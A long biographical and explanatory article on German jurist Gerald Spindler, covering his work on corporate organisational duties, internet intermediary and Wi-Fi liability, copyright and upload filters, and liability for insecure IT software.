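# Gerald Spindler: career and work on IT law and liability

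## Education, habilitation and the Göttingen chair

Gerald Spindler (1960–2023) was a German jurist and economist. From 1997 until his death he held the chair for civil law, commercial and economic law, comparative law, and multimedia and telecommunications law at the University of Göttingen. He worked on company law and on internet and information technology law. Much of his writing in both fields concerns who has to pay when an organisation, or a technical system it builds or runs, harms somebody.

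Practising lawyers encountered Spindler's work mainly in commentaries, German reference books that explain a statute section by section and that courts and lawyers consult daily and cite. He wrote commentary on the duties of company directors under the Stock Corporation Act and co-edited Spindler/Schuster, a commentary on the law of electronic media. He also advised German and European legislators on rules for the internet.

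He died suddenly on 11 September 2023, aged 62. His colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law wrote in *In remembrance of Gerald Spindler* (2023) that his expertise ranged from corporate and capital markets law to internet, IT, copyright and e-commerce law.

### Training in law and economics

Spindler was born in Braunschweig on 18 December 1960, according to the Niedersächsische Bibliographie's entry *Spindler, Gerald*. He studied law in Frankfurt am Main, Geneva and Lausanne. He also completed a degree in economics at Hagen, Germany's distance-learning university, according to JurOA's 2022 profile *Gerald Spindler*. He passed both of the state examinations that Germany requires of judges and attorneys.

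In Frankfurt he worked as a research fellow for Hans-Joachim Mertens, a professor of private law, and at an institute for foreign and international economic law. His doctorate was a work of comparative law. *Chair Holder*, the English biography on his faculty's website at the University of Göttingen, dates it to 1993 and gives its subject as "Law and Consolidated Companies", more usually called corporate groups in English. A corporate group is a set of companies under common management, each of them a separate legal person that answers for its own debts, so a parent company can direct a business without automatically paying for what goes wrong in it.

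Three years later, in 1996, Spindler finished a second large thesis, on the organisational duties of companies. It was for his habilitation, the thesis and examination that traditionally qualify a German scholar for a professorship. The English biography mistranslates this as a "PhD", but he already had his doctorate. Current regulations at the Universität zu Lübeck (2025) define a habilitation as formal proof that a scholar can represent an academic subject independently in research and teaching. Kahle, in an essay defending the habilitation against the newer junior professorship, traces it to the founding of Berlin's university in the early nineteenth century and says other universities followed Berlin's example.

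A habilitation covers named subjects, which in Spindler's case were civil law, commercial and economic law, private international law, comparative law and labour law. He taught in Bielefeld and Dresden before Göttingen appointed him to a chair (*Lehrstuhl*) in 1997. In the German system, a chair is a full professorship with a fixed set of subjects and usually its own staff. His staff at Göttingen worked largely on e-commerce, the faculty's term for internet and telecommunications law.

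### Four forms of liability

Readers need some basic concepts of German private law to follow Spindler's habilitation and most of his later writing on software and machines. The example of a bakery that delivers its bread by van is enough to illustrate these concepts.

Liability generally depends on fault. Under § 823 of the Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, BGB), a person who intentionally or carelessly injures someone else's body, health or property has to pay for the harm. If a bakery's driver reverses without looking and breaks a cyclist's arm, the driver is liable. The Code defines carelessness in § 276 as failing to take the care that dealings with others require. *Organisationspflichten* (Grüninger, Jantz and colleagues, 2012) explains that the courts apply an objective standard based on what a prudent and conscientious member of the relevant trade would have done, so a driver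 cannot plead inexperience.

The duty of care (*Verkehrspflicht*) extends this rule to people who merely fail to act. Whoever creates or controls a source of danger must take reasonable precautions for others. Suppose the bakery mops its shop floor during opening hours, puts up no warning, and a customer slips. The bakery made the floor slippery and let the public walk on it. König (2023), in *Unternehmenshaftung*, a study of firms' liability in tort, discusses such duties under four headings: the creation of a danger, control over it, the protection of other people's reliance, and the balance of costs and benefits. Weighing costs against benefits limits the duty, so a bakery need not post an attendant at every wet patch.

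Strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*) requires no fault. The legislature imposes it on activities that are dangerous but permitted, and the standard case is keeping a car. If a well-maintained tyre on a van bursts and the van hits a pedestrian, the keeper has to pay even though neither keeper nor driver did anything wrong. German courts do not extend strict liability by analogy to new dangers, so applying it to a new technology requires legislation.

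Product liability falls on the manufacturer. If a van's brakes fail because of a factory defect and a pedestrian is injured, the pedestrian can sue the manufacturer on two grounds. The first is § 823, which requires fault, but the courts have reversed the burden of proof. Once the pedestrian shows that the van left the factory with a defect, the manufacturer has to show that it was not careless. The second is a separate statute, based on EU law, under which the manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was not at fault. Blaum contrasts fault liability with strict liability and counts such easing of the burden of proof, in the broadest sense, among the variants of these two pure types.

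### The argument of the habilitation

How the bakery organised its work made no difference in any of these examples, but it begins to matter once the bakery has two hundred vans. For example, a van with worn brakes might hit somebody and put them in hospital. The driver did not know about the wear, the mechanic had no instruction to inspect that van, and the manager had assumed that the mechanic inspected all of them. Each of them may have behaved acceptably.

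The Civil Code of 1900 deals with this poorly. Under § 831, an employer is liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, unless it proves that it selected and supervised them with care. This can be easier to prove in a large firm, because the owner, who cannot watch everyone, shows only that he chose and supervised the senior manager carefully and leaves the rest to the chain of command. König counts this "decentralised" defence among the unsolved problems of German law. The courts have responded mainly by deriving duties of organisation from § 823 and placing them on the firm itself. The firm is then liable for its own failure to arrange the work safely, whichever employee made the last mistake.

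The Federal Court of Justice decided BGH (1996), a case involving this kind of defence, in the year of Spindler's habilitation. A firm's dangerous-goods officer had supplied a container for a transport but neglected to check it. The container was unsuitable for dangerous goods and exploded. The appeal court held that the firm was not liable under § 831 because it had trained and monitored its dangerous-goods staff continuously since 1985 and, in that court's view, had also met its other duties of supervision and organisation. Grüninger and colleagues cite the Federal Court's judgment for the organisational precautions that such a business must take.

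Spindler's thesis examines when the law may require a firm to organise itself in a particular way to avoid harming others, and how far such requirements should go. Göttingen University Press published it in open access as *Unternehmensorganisationspflichten* (2011), fifteen years after he finished it. As the subtitle indicates, it covers regulatory concepts in both private and public law, and its purpose was to consider the two together. According to its abstract, private and criminal lawyers had long known the idea of an organisational duty but had hardly ever placed it in a wider context. Public law, after hesitant beginnings in the 1980s, had meanwhile imposed such duties in one field after another, most prominently in finance, where detailed rules governed how a firm must set up its risk management.

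Grüninger and colleagues describe the same fragmentation from the manager's perspective. Courts and scholars derive duties of organisation, supervision and control from the duty of care in the main company statutes, which do not mention them explicitly. Under § 130 of the Act on Regulatory Offences, for example, the owner of a business must select staff carefully, organise their work, instruct and train them, supervise them and respond to breaches. A merchant must also keep up with the regulations of the trade and take legal advice when in doubt.

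Spindler brought these strands together. He examined the legal and constitutional foundations of the duties, then business economists' attempts to define good organisation, including quality management and the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). He then turned to the consequences in private and criminal law, including liability within corporate groups and the personal responsibility of directors. The plan reflects his training in economics, since a lawyer without it would have been less likely to draw on ISO standards in a theory of duties.

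He concluded that legislators and courts should prescribe less about how firms organise themselves and should set goals instead. A structural rule, for example, would require a bakery to appoint a brake officer, inspect its vans every few thousand kilometres and complete a signed form. A rule that sets a goal would require that no van leave the yard with brakes below a certain performance, and the bakery could decide how to meet that standard.

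There are good arguments for this. Firms usually know their own processes better than an authority does, and a corner shop and a haulage group need different arrangements. A firm can also formally comply with a structural rule without removing the danger. In the container case, the appeal court found the firm's training and monitoring adequate, even though the container had exploded.

Goals are hard to enforce before anything has gone wrong. A banking supervisor can check whether a bank has a risk department, but may discover a missed goal only when the bank collapses. An injured person can also prove a missing inspection record more easily than a general failure to run a safe business. If a court judged a firm only by whether it reached the goal, fault liability would in effect become strict liability. Fault law therefore still needs some measure of how much effort toward a goal is enough,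 and that measure tends to bring back the detail that Spindler wanted to remove. Technical standards are one possible source of such a measure, which may be why he discussed them at such length.

Legislators have mostly taken the opposite approach. The 2011 abstract already describes very detailed rules for finance, and later supply chain statutes have added further organisational duties. Scholars have not settled the basic question. König's book, itself a habilitation accepted in Cologne in 2022, criticises German law for lacking strict employer liability, citing the economics of harm prevention, risk bearing and administrative cost. His own account relies mainly on the firm's direct liability and divides organisational risks into those of staff, processes, technology and products. In his preface, König expects some readers to find his proposals too bold and others too timid.

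### Göttingen and company law

Spindler stayed in Göttingen for the rest of his career. He was dean of the law faculty in 2000/2001 and its financial dean from 2002 to 2004. He directed the Institute of Agricultural Law and belonged to other university centres, including those for medical law and digital humanities. He was also a member of the Göttingen Academy of Sciences and deputy chairman of the publications committee of the union of German academies. From 2021 he sat on the working group for DEAL, the German project for open-access agreements with scientific publishers. He had already founded JIPITEC, an open-access law journal. A few years before joining the DEAL group, he was recruited to an EU expert group on new technologies and liability.

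The University of Göttingen credits him with more than 100 articles in law reviews, as well as books and expert opinions. This figure is undated and is best read as a minimum, since it may well be an early count that nobody revised. The text it appears in has evidently been expanded over time, with entries ranging from a conference in 2000 to his appointment in 2021.

Spindler was known for company law as well as internet law. Grüninger and colleagues rely on his 2008 commentary for the basic standard in § 93 of the Stock Corporation Act, which governs the liability of the management board. A board member must take the same care as someone who runs an enterprise of similar kind and size as a trustee of other people's property. The same section contains the business judgment rule, which protects directors from liability for decisions that turn out badly if they could reasonably believe they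 were acting on adequate information and for the good of the company. Spindler also edited a series on German and European company and capital markets law with Holger Fleischer and Hanno Merkt. Volume 128 is Fischer's 2018 dissertation on the business judgment rule, *Die Business Judgment Rule als typübergreifendes Institut*.

He was also an editor of a journal on compliance, the measures firms take to keep themselves and their staff within the law. Its first issue of 2010 opened with Rieble's *Zivilrechtliche Haftung der Compliance-Agenten* (2010), on the liability of compliance officers after a criminal panel of the Federal Court of Justice had held that they can have a legal duty to prevent offences. The subject was close to that of Spindler's habilitation, which dealt with the firm's duty to organise itself, but concerned the personal liability of an employee.

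Spindler served for many years on the advisory board of the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law and helped to organise its conferences on company law in Germany and abroad. With Fleischer and Andrés Recalde he edited a volume on family firms and closed companies in Germany and Spain, which the institute lists under 2021. He spoke at a German-Spanish symposium in Madrid in May 2023, four months before his death.

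The IT law journal *Computer und Recht* published an obituary, *Nachruf auf Prof. Dr. Gerald Spindler (18.12.1960 bis 11.9.2023)* (2023). *JuristenZeitung*, which covers all of German law, followed in January 2024 with Klöhn's *Gerald Spindler (1960-2023)* (2024). The German Society for Law and Informatics (DGRI), where he had been vice-chairman for several years, dedicated the opening of its 2023 conference in Hamburg to his memory. *DGRI-Jahrestagung 2023* (Dieler, 2024) reports that his Göttingen colleague Andreas Wiebe spoke there about him as a person and as a scholar.

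## Editorships and advice on internet and copyright law

Germany passed its first statutes on internet provider liability in 1997, the year Spindler came to Göttingen, and has rewritten them every few years since. Spindler spent much of the next quarter-century explaining these rules to practitioners and telling legislators where he thought they had gone wrong.

### The commentary and the journals

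Spindler and Fabian Schuster, an attorney in Düsseldorf, edited *Recht der elektronischen Medien* ("Law of Electronic Media") for the Munich publisher C.H. Beck. Lawyers call the book Spindler/Schuster. A dispute about a single website can involve contract law, data protection, trade marks, copyright and unfair competition. In the third edition, Spindler, Schuster and colleagues (2015) comment on the relevant parts of all of these, as well as broadcasting and telecommunications law. The editors complain in the foreword that new statutes, directives and judgments make almost every section out of date as soon as it is finished.

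Judges use a commentary, which does not bind them, to find earlier decisions on a provision and the arguments for competing readings of it. They cite the contributor who wrote the passage. The third edition had more than thirty contributors, mostly attorneys and professors, along with two judges.

The fourth edition, by Spindler, Schuster and Anton (2019) and many others, has 2,927 pages. The fifth, in two volumes, came out on 12 November 2025, according to Bauermeister (2025), in *Spindler/Schuster/Kaesling*. Katharina Kaesling now edits it with Schuster, although TU Dresden's announcement *Published* (2025) still lists Spindler as an editor. According to a bookseller's description on Bookbot, the main addition is the EU's new digital legislation. Spindler also wrote a commentary on the Telemedia Act, *TMG* (2018), with Schmitz and Liesching.

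Spindler founded and co-edited JIPITEC, a journal on intellectual property, information technology and e-commerce law. The journal has won awards from research foundations, according to Periscope's biography *Prof Dr Gerald Spindler*. One of its articles, Belli and Sappa's *The Intermediary Conundrum* (2017), has a licence that lets anyone pass the text on electronically and offer it for download. Spindler was also one of six editors of *Information und Recht*, a book series at C.H. Beck. Volume 75, Hartmann's *Unterlassungsansprüche im Internet* (2009), is a Potsdam dissertation on court orders against platforms over their users' posts.

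His biographies also mention a leading German review of internet and telecommunications law without naming it. The University of Göttingen lists him as an editor of one such review, Periscope two. *Computer und Recht* is a likely candidate for the unnamed review. He published there regularly, and in 2011 he, Schuster and three others signed a tribute in it to Michael Bartsch on his 65th birthday. Editors often write such tributes, but signing one does not prove that he was an editor.

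### Advice to legislators and academies

Spindler advised on the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 and its Information Society Directive of 2001, according to the University of Göttingen. The first protects intermediaries, the firms that carry, store or give access to other people's content. But the second, which deals with copyright, entitles rights holders to court orders against those firms.

The European Commission later paid for a review of the first directive. Spindler co-wrote the resulting *Study on the liability of Internet intermediaries* (Van der Perre, Verbiest and colleagues, 2007), which included country reports such as Verbiest's on the Netherlands (2007). Spindler used the study to propose rules on court orders against intermediaries, which the directive had largely left to national law. The EFF, an American digital rights group, later relied on the study in its response to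 a Commission consultation and asked for clearer limits on such orders.

In 2012 he was general rapporteur on personality rights online for the Juristentag, a conference held every two years where German jurists debate proposals for legislation. His report is titled *Persönlichkeitsschutz im Internet*. Personality rights protect a person's reputation, privacy and image. Someone defamed in a pseudonymous post often cannot find its author and can only pursue the platform. The same year he published an article on court orders against hosts in such cases. Periscope reports that he was also an outside consultant to the German government during the negotiations on the General Data Protection Regulation.

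EconBiz, an economics library database, lists Spindler as copyright officer of the Union of German Academies. He also sat on the DEAL group, whose agreements with publishers let German institutions read the publishers' journals and publish in them with open access. For ISPA, the association of Austrian internet providers, he worked on *Rights Clearance for Online Music*, a commissioned study of five European countries. It found that an online music service struggled even to establish who owned which rights, and it discussed shared databases and licences covering several countries.

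### A guest on the café's Wi-Fi

Suppose a guest uses a café's free Wi-Fi to share a film on a file-sharing network. The film company can trace the upload to the café's connection but usually not to the guest, so it makes its claim against the café.

The claimant will not get damages from the café. The E-Commerce Directive only protects against liability, as a briefing for the European Parliament (2020) explains, and national law decides whether there is any liability. Under Article 12, a provider that merely carries data is protected if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the content, and the café does none of these things. A host, which stores content, has weaker protection under Article 14 and loses it if it fails to act promptly once it knows of illegal material. Germany adopted these rules in §§ 7 to 10 of its Telemedia Act (*Telemediengesetz*, TMG).

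However, Article 12 also lets courts order a provider to end or prevent an infringement. German courts did this through *Störerhaftung*, literally the liability of a "disturber", which they developed from an owner's claim against people who interfere with his property. Hartmann lists four conditions. Somebody must have infringed a right, the defendant must have been able to prevent it, the right holder must have no duty to tolerate it, and the defendant must have breached a duty to check. The defendant need not be at fault. The court orders the defendant to stop the infringement and prevent another, but awards no compensation for past infringement.

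Before suing, the film company's attorney normally sends a warning letter (*Abmahnung*) demanding a binding promise to stop. If the letter is justified, the café still has to reimburse the attorney's fee. In a 2015 bill before the German federal parliament (Bundestag), the government cited this risk to explain why small businesses such as cafés and hotels avoided offering Wi-Fi.

In the leading case, the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2010 on a man who said that a stranger must have used his home network. The court required private operators to take reasonable precautions, such as changing the factory settings and switching on the router's security. Spindler discussed the judgment in his *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Telemediengesetzes* (2015), a written statement to the Bundestag on the bill to amend the Telemedia Act. He thought the judges had overlooked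 that every Wi-Fi network, private or commercial, gives access to the internet and so deserves an access provider's protection from liability.

He also doubted that the court's solution would work in a café. A password on a family's router limits the suspects to the family, but anyone who came in that day could have used a password written on a café's blackboard. The bill required guests to declare that they would not break the law, but Spindler did not expect this to deter anyone who intended to break it.

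### The 2017 Wi-Fi bill

In 2015 the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, wanted to exempt Wi-Fi operators from Störerhaftung altogether. Spindler replied that EU law ruled this out. Article 8(3) of the Information Society Directive requires member states to let rights holders seek orders against intermediaries whose services others use to infringe copyright. In *UPC Telekabel* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice had applied this to access providers, since infringing material cannot reach their customers without them. Member states may set the conditions and procedure for such orders, so he thought they did not have to allow blocking orders in particular but did have to leave rights holders some way to obtain a remedy.

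The Bundesrat's supporters could cite a pilot project in Brandenburg in which nobody had asked for a user's identity over a copyright infringement. Spindler accepted that public Wi-Fi might cause little piracy in practice, but this did not change his legal argument, because rights holders need a remedy for infringement however rare it is.

The 2016 act treated Wi-Fi operators as access providers. The governing parties meant to end Störerhaftung for them as well, but said so only in their explanation of the amendments. Weeks after the act came into force, the Court of Justice decided *McFadden* (2016), a case about a shop's open Wi-Fi. It held that the operator owed no damages, but that a court could order him to prevent further infringements, for instance with a password that users received only after identifying themselves. Mantz explained in a statement to the Deutscher Bundestag that such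 an order did not breach the E-Commerce Directive.

The government responded with its *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Telemediengesetzes* (2017). This bill freed access providers from damages, orders to stop infringements, and the cost of warning letters. Authorities could no longer make Wi-Fi operators register users, require a password or permanently close the service. In return, § 7(4) gave owners of intellectual property a new claim to have a Wi-Fi operator block the means of infringement, if the block was proportionate and no other remedy was available. Owners would normally have to pursue the infringer and the host first.

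Spindler wrote about the plans twice in *Computer und Recht* that spring. In the title of the second article he called the bill "Verschlimmbesserung und Europarechtswidrigkeit", an improvement that makes things worse and a breach of EU law. Two objections to the bill follow from his 2015 reasoning. He had accepted the earlier draft because its list of reasonable measures was open, so a court could still add whatever EU law required, but the 2017 bill replaced that list with a single remedy. The bill also exempted all access providers from the old orders but gave rights holders the new claim only against those offering Wi-Fi. As worded, it gave a film company no equivalent claim against the provider of a wired connection.

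The government argued that the E-Commerce Directive allows court orders but does not require them, and that the blocking claim satisfied the copyright directive. It did not think *McFadden* made passwords compulsory. The German court in that case had asked the Court of Justice about only three possible measures. It had left out a milder one, blocking file-sharing ports or particular websites, which a café could do in its router settings. The government's practical reasons were that towns, shops and hospitals wanted to offer Wi-Fi, that fear of legal costs had put Germany behind other countries, and that legal streaming had reduced the temptation to pirate.

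Rights holders objected that the bill removed every recognised way of making access providers end an infringement. The Bundestag still passed it in its last week of sittings before the 2017 election, after the Christian Democrats dropped their resistance, as their coalition partners Held, Flisek and Klingbeil reported in *Durchbruch beim WLAN-Gesetz*.

The Federal Court of Justice applied the new law in *Dead Island* (2018), a case about file-sharing of a computer game. It accepted that the blocking claim had replaced Störerhaftung for access providers, but extended the claim by analogy to wired connections. The government's reform survived, though the need to extend it supported Spindler's view that the claim should not have been limited to Wi-Fi.

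### What copyright is for

In these disputes Spindler insisted on rights that EU law gave to copyright owners, but he was much less sure that copyright served its purpose. He set out his doubts on 10 February 2006 in a lecture to the Göttingen Academy, *Urheberrecht in der Wissens- und Informationsgesellschaft*.

Spindler began with two justifications for copyright. German law treats a work as part of its author's personality, so an author who sells the right to exploit it can still object if somebody distorts it. The economic justification, mainly American, rests on incentives. Anybody can easily copy a text, so without an exclusive right the author could not get paid for the effort of writing it. But such a right also keeps other people away from knowledge they could build on. The law therefore protects the expression of an idea, such as a programmer's code, but not the idea itself, such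 as the algorithm behind the code.

Spindler doubted that this incentive motivates authors, because behavioural economists had shown that investors often depart from rational calculation and authors may not consider their later exclusive rights when they start a new work. He thought the incentive might affect only publishers and other exploiters, but offered no data. His doubt is most convincing for scholars, who live on salaries and write for reputation, and less so for freelance novelists or software companies. Publishers can also pass the incentive on to authors through the advances they are willing to pay. Spindler warned against generalising from one market to another.

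He then considered who profits. The internet had cut the cost of distributing information almost to zero, but the volume of information made good work harder to find. Search engines and prestigious journals had become gatekeepers because readers relied on them to decide what was worth reading. Authors want to appear where readers look, and the best authors attract more readers, which strengthens the gatekeepers' position. In science, this had helped a few publishers to raise prices while some authors paid to have their work printed. He concluded that copyright in many markets had become a disguised form of market regulation that favoured those who exploit works commercially and applied the same rules to hip-hop, buildings, databases and research papers.

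Spindler saw a difficulty with open access, even though it was an obvious answer for publicly funded research. If nobody pays for an article, its price cannot indicate its quality. He cited George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, which shows how bad goods drive out good ones when buyers cannot tell them apart. Open-access journals would therefore need reliable quality control, and probably public money to pay for it. Another obstacle was that young scholars had to publish in the top-ranked journals to advance their careers. Spindler mentioned a proposal, which legislators had postponed, to let authors put their own articles online after a waiting period. Germany introduced such a right in 2013 for articles from largely publicly funded research.

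### Upload filters and the Digital Services Act

Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, large platforms for users' videos and music can no longer rely on the liability exemption for hosts in cases of copyright infringement. A platform must seek licences for what its users upload. If it has no licence for a work, it is liable unless it made its best efforts to obtain one and to keep out works that rights holders had identified to it. It must also remove infringing copies on notice and try to prevent them from being uploaded again. A large video platform needs software to do this, known as an upload filter, which compares each upload with a database. The directive also protects quotation and parody, which a filter can easily misclassify as infringement.

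Spindler asked in the title of his first long article on the directive whether it was "bittersweet". In 2020 he examined the options for putting Article 17 into German law. In 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the article against a challenge by Poland, on condition that filters distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads. Spindler did not regard the ruling as the end of the dispute, and stated in the subtitle of an article that year that protecting fundamental rights remained up to the legislatures and courts of the member states.

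Germany had already tried to provide that protection. Its 2021 act on platforms' copyright liability, the subject of the chapter *§§ 1-12, § 14, § 17 UrhDaG* (2025) in the new Spindler/Schuster, stops platforms from automatically blocking certain uploads that are presumably lawful, such as short extracts mixed with other material. Rights holders reply that the directive contains no such presumption and that a popular film loses value in the hours before anybody handles a complaint. They add that platforms earn money from the uploads and can stop them more cheaply than anyone else. The briefing for the European Parliament accepts the point about cost for intermediaries generally, because the alternative is to pursue individual and often anonymous users. But the main argument for national safeguards is that platforms will tend to block too much if they risk liability for letting a film through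 and little for blocking a parody.

The Digital Services Act, an EU regulation of 2022, has since replaced the E-Commerce Directive's rules on intermediaries' liability. It keeps the liability shields almost unchanged and adds duties for how providers run their services. Online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders, for example, have special duties of diligence. The accompanying German act, the *Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz* of 2024, replaced the Telemedia Act and most of the Network Enforcement Act, a 2017 statute on illegal content on social networks. Spindler's survey of the draft German act appeared in September 2023, the month he died. Little has changed for the café, whose shield is now in Article 4 of the EU regulation. The film company's blocking claim is now in § 8 of the German act.

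## The 2007 report on who answers for insecure IT

The disputes over café Wi-Fi were mostly about preventing further infringement, but someone who loses files to a computer virus usually wants compensation. They can seek it not only from the attacker but also from the company that wrote the vulnerable software, the owner of the infected computer that spread the virus, and the internet provider that carried the data.

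Spindler examined the responsibilities of IT manufacturers, users and intermediaries in *Verantwortlichkeiten von IT-Herstellern, Nutzern und Intermediären* (2007), which he wrote for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (*Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik*, BSI). In *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2007* (2007), the BSI reported that threats had kept rising since its first such survey in 2005, and that people's growing dependence on IT at work and at home was adding to the risk.

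### The economic method

Spindler used economics to ask how liability affects behaviour. A liability rule influences how much care people take and how much they engage in a risky activity, and it determines who bears the remaining loss. He also applied this approach in *Steuerungsfunktionen des Produkthaftungsrechts im IT-Recht und Reformbedarf* (2007), an essay on how product liability steers behaviour in IT and where it needed reform.

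In a simple example of the standard economic model, with invented figures, a software company has to decide how thoroughly to test a program for security flaws before selling it.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €10 million | €10 million |
| Thorough | €2 million | €3 million | €5 million |
| Exhaustive | €7 million | €1 million | €8 million |

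Thorough testing has the lowest total cost. More testing would cost another €5 million and prevent only €2 million of harm. But a company that never has to pay for harm looks only at the cost of testing, and will be tempted to do none. Customers could correct this by paying more for secure software, but few can judge security before they buy. They also have little reason to pay to protect strangers whom their computers might harm.

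Under fault liability, if the courts require thorough testing, a company that does it pays €2 million for the tests and owes nothing for the remaining harm. Without tests, it can expect to pay €10 million in damages. Under strict liability, it would pay €5 million with thorough testing, which is still its cheapest option. In this simple case, both rules lead the company to take the same level of care.

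Fault liability and strict liability differ in who bears the remaining €3 million. Under fault liability, the victims bear it, so the program's price leaves out part of the harm it causes, and the company may sell too many copies or add too many risky features. Strict liability puts this harm into the price. However, full compensation can make victims less careful about backing up their files, unless a court reduces their damages for contributory negligence. Software flaws are also harder to insure against than car accidents. An insurer can cover car accidents cheaply because they happen largely independently, but a single software flaw can hit millions of computers on the same day.

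Fault liability also depends on a court knowing roughly the figures in the table. In practice, a judge doesn't have these figures and needs another way to decide how much testing was enough.

### A hijacked home computer

A flaw in a widely used operating system could let an attacker take over a home computer without the owner noticing. The attacker could then use that computer to break into a small online shop's server and delete its customer files. He could also use it and thousands of others to flood the shop's website with requests, keeping it offline for two days.

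The attacker is liable, but the shop will probably never find him. The shop has no contract with the software manufacturer, the computer's owner or the owner's access provider, so it needs a tort claim against one of them.

**The manufacturer** owes a duty of care under § 823 of the Civil Code to people who are not its customers. It must design the program to the standard that science and technology allow at the time of sale. Nobody can write a large program without errors, so a flaw does not by itself prove carelessness. A shop harmed by the flaw has a much better case if it was a well-known type that ordinary tests would have found. The attacker's crime does not necessarily excuse the manufacturer, since security measures exist to keep attackers out.

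After the sale, a manufacturer still has to monitor its products in use and respond to dangers it discovers, but it does not always have to repair them for free. In 2008, a year after Spindler's report, the Federal Court of Justice decided a case about electrically adjustable care beds with a dangerous design. A nursing-care insurer had paid to refit its beds and wanted the manufacturer to reimburse it. The court refused because tort law required the manufacturer only to avert the danger, and a warning could be enough for that.

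For software, this reasoning would let a manufacturer publish a warning and leave the flaw unpatched. But the court allowed for stricter duties where users are likely to ignore a warning and endanger others. The hijacked computer fits this description well, because its owner loses little by ignoring the warning, and the shop, which bears the damage, never receives it.

The owner of the computer also controls a source of danger. The owner's legal duties depend on what an ordinary person knows and can do at reasonable cost. An amateur cannot look for unknown flaws in an operating system but can let it install updates automatically.

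Courts had begun to work out such expectations in disputes about users' own losses. In 2004 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a telephone customer whose computer had secretly dialled expensive numbers. It held that he did not need protective software unless he had a specific reason to suspect such a program. In December 2007 the Regional Court of Cologne was stricter, expecting a bank customer to use current antivirus software and a firewall and to install security updates regularly. By that standard, the computer owner in our example would be careless if a patch had been available for months, but not if the attacker struck before the manufacturer had released one.

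The access provider may be able to prevent this harm at the lowest cost, since it can see when a private connection suddenly starts sending thousands of requests a minute. But the exemption for firms that merely carry data protected it from damages, and the E-Commerce Directive barred member states from imposing a general duty to monitor traffic. Telecommunications secrecy also restricted what it could inspect. The economic case for giving providers more responsibility therefore conflicted with rules that legislators had made for other reasons, above all to protect communication.

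### Where the shop's claim fails

Even if the shop can show that someone was careless, it may recover nothing. § 823(1) protects certain interests, including property, but does not cover purely financial loss. The Civil Code defines a thing as a physical object, which makes deleted files a difficult case. In 1995 the Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe treated the deletion of data as damage to the disk that held them. A year later, the Regional Court of Konstanz ruled that electronic data lacked the physical substance that property requires. The Karlsruhe approach helps a shop that owns its server, but is less help to one that rents storage space, because someone else owns the damaged disk.

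The two days of lost sales are harder to recover. Courts sometimes treat the loss of an object's use as property damage. In a 1970 case, a collapsed embankment trapped a ship in a canal, and the Federal Court of Justice awarded damages for that ship but not for barges that could no longer get in. The shop can compare its server to the trapped ship. The manufacturer will reply that the server was intact and merely busy, and that the shop lost only income.

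The shop could not have recovered under the no-fault product liability statute either, because the statute covered property damage only to things intended and mainly used for private purposes. It was also unclear whether all software counted as a product, which the statute defined as a movable thing or electricity. Most lawyers accepted that software on a disc qualified, but they disagreed about downloads. The EU's new Product Liability Directive settles that dispute by expressly including software.

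The shop also faces problems of proof. It has to show that the program was defective when it left the manufacturer, and that the attacker got in through this flaw rather than, say, a weak password. A claim against the computer's owner also requires proof that this particular machine took part and that an update would have stopped the attack. The manufacturer has the source code and the test records, while the attacker may have erased the traces on the computer. The courts require the manufacturer to disprove fault, but only after the shop has proved the defect. Prima facie evidence requires a typical course of events, and attacks vary a great deal.

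### The proposed IT security act

Spindler proposed an IT security act to deal with some of these problems. The statute would contain only basic requirements, and technical standards would supply the detail. A manufacturer that met the standards would be presumed to meet the legal requirements. The act would also codify prima facie evidence for civil cases, so that the standards would matter in suits for damages.

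The EU has regulated machinery and toys in a similar way since the 1980s. Legislators state what a product must achieve, standards bodies work out how, and manufacturers may use another method if they can show it is as good. This approach also fits the preference for goals in Spindler's habilitation, with technical standards now used to judge whether effort is sufficient.

In the example, a standard might require manufacturers to test for common types of flaw and to have a procedure for releasing patches. The shop could then point to a missing test instead of reconstructing how the manufacturer develops software. A manufacturer that had followed the standard could show this without disclosing its source code to the court. German courts already reason like this about accident-prevention rules. When somebody ignores such a rule and the accident it was meant to prevent occurs, the courts tend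 to infer that the breach caused it.

Standards also have weaknesses. Committees need years to agree on one, while attackers can change their methods within days. A manufacturer might therefore follow an approved standard and still sell software with a flaw that specialists already know about. Large companies can afford to send staff to the committees and may write the rules to suit their own products, while a small firm or a group of volunteers may find even the paperwork too expensive. Treating compliance as prima facie evidence solves only the problem of outdated standards, because the other side can rebut the inference, for example by showing that the danger was already well known. German courts also treat technical standards as a minimum and sometimes require more.

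The act would have made carelessness easier to prove, but the shop's lost sales would still not have counted as property damage, and the manufacturer would still not have had to pay for a flaw that careful testing would have missed.

The constitution did not clearly oblige Germany to adopt such a law either. In a statement for an expert hearing in the Bundestag, Heckmann (2011) called online security one of the elementary challenges for a society in the information age. He did not think the state had yet breached its duty to protect its citizens, but he considered liability for insecure IT worth discussing. On this view, the legislature was free to choose whether to adopt a scheme like Spindler's.

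### The 2015 IT Security Act

Germany passed an IT Security Act in 2015, but it dealt mainly with organisations that use IT. *IT-Sicherheit nach dem neuen IT-Sicherheitsgesetz* (Bernhardt and Ruhmann, 2015) summarises the Act's two aims as better security in companies and better protection of citizens online. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, had to maintain a minimum level of security and report incidents to the BSI. The government expected this to affect at most about 2,000 operators.

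The act shared one feature with Spindler's proposal. It required precautions that took account of the state of the art and let industry associations suggest standards for their sectors, which the BSI would assess. An operator could use an approved standard to show that it had met its duty.

Software manufacturers faced few new obligations. The BSI could ask them to help fix a problem in an infrastructure operator's systems, but they had no general duty to sell secure products. The access provider in the example, however, now had to tell a customer if it learned that the customer's computer was causing disruption and, where feasible, point to tools for removing the cause. This was a much lighter burden than monitoring all traffic, and it relied on what the provider already knew.

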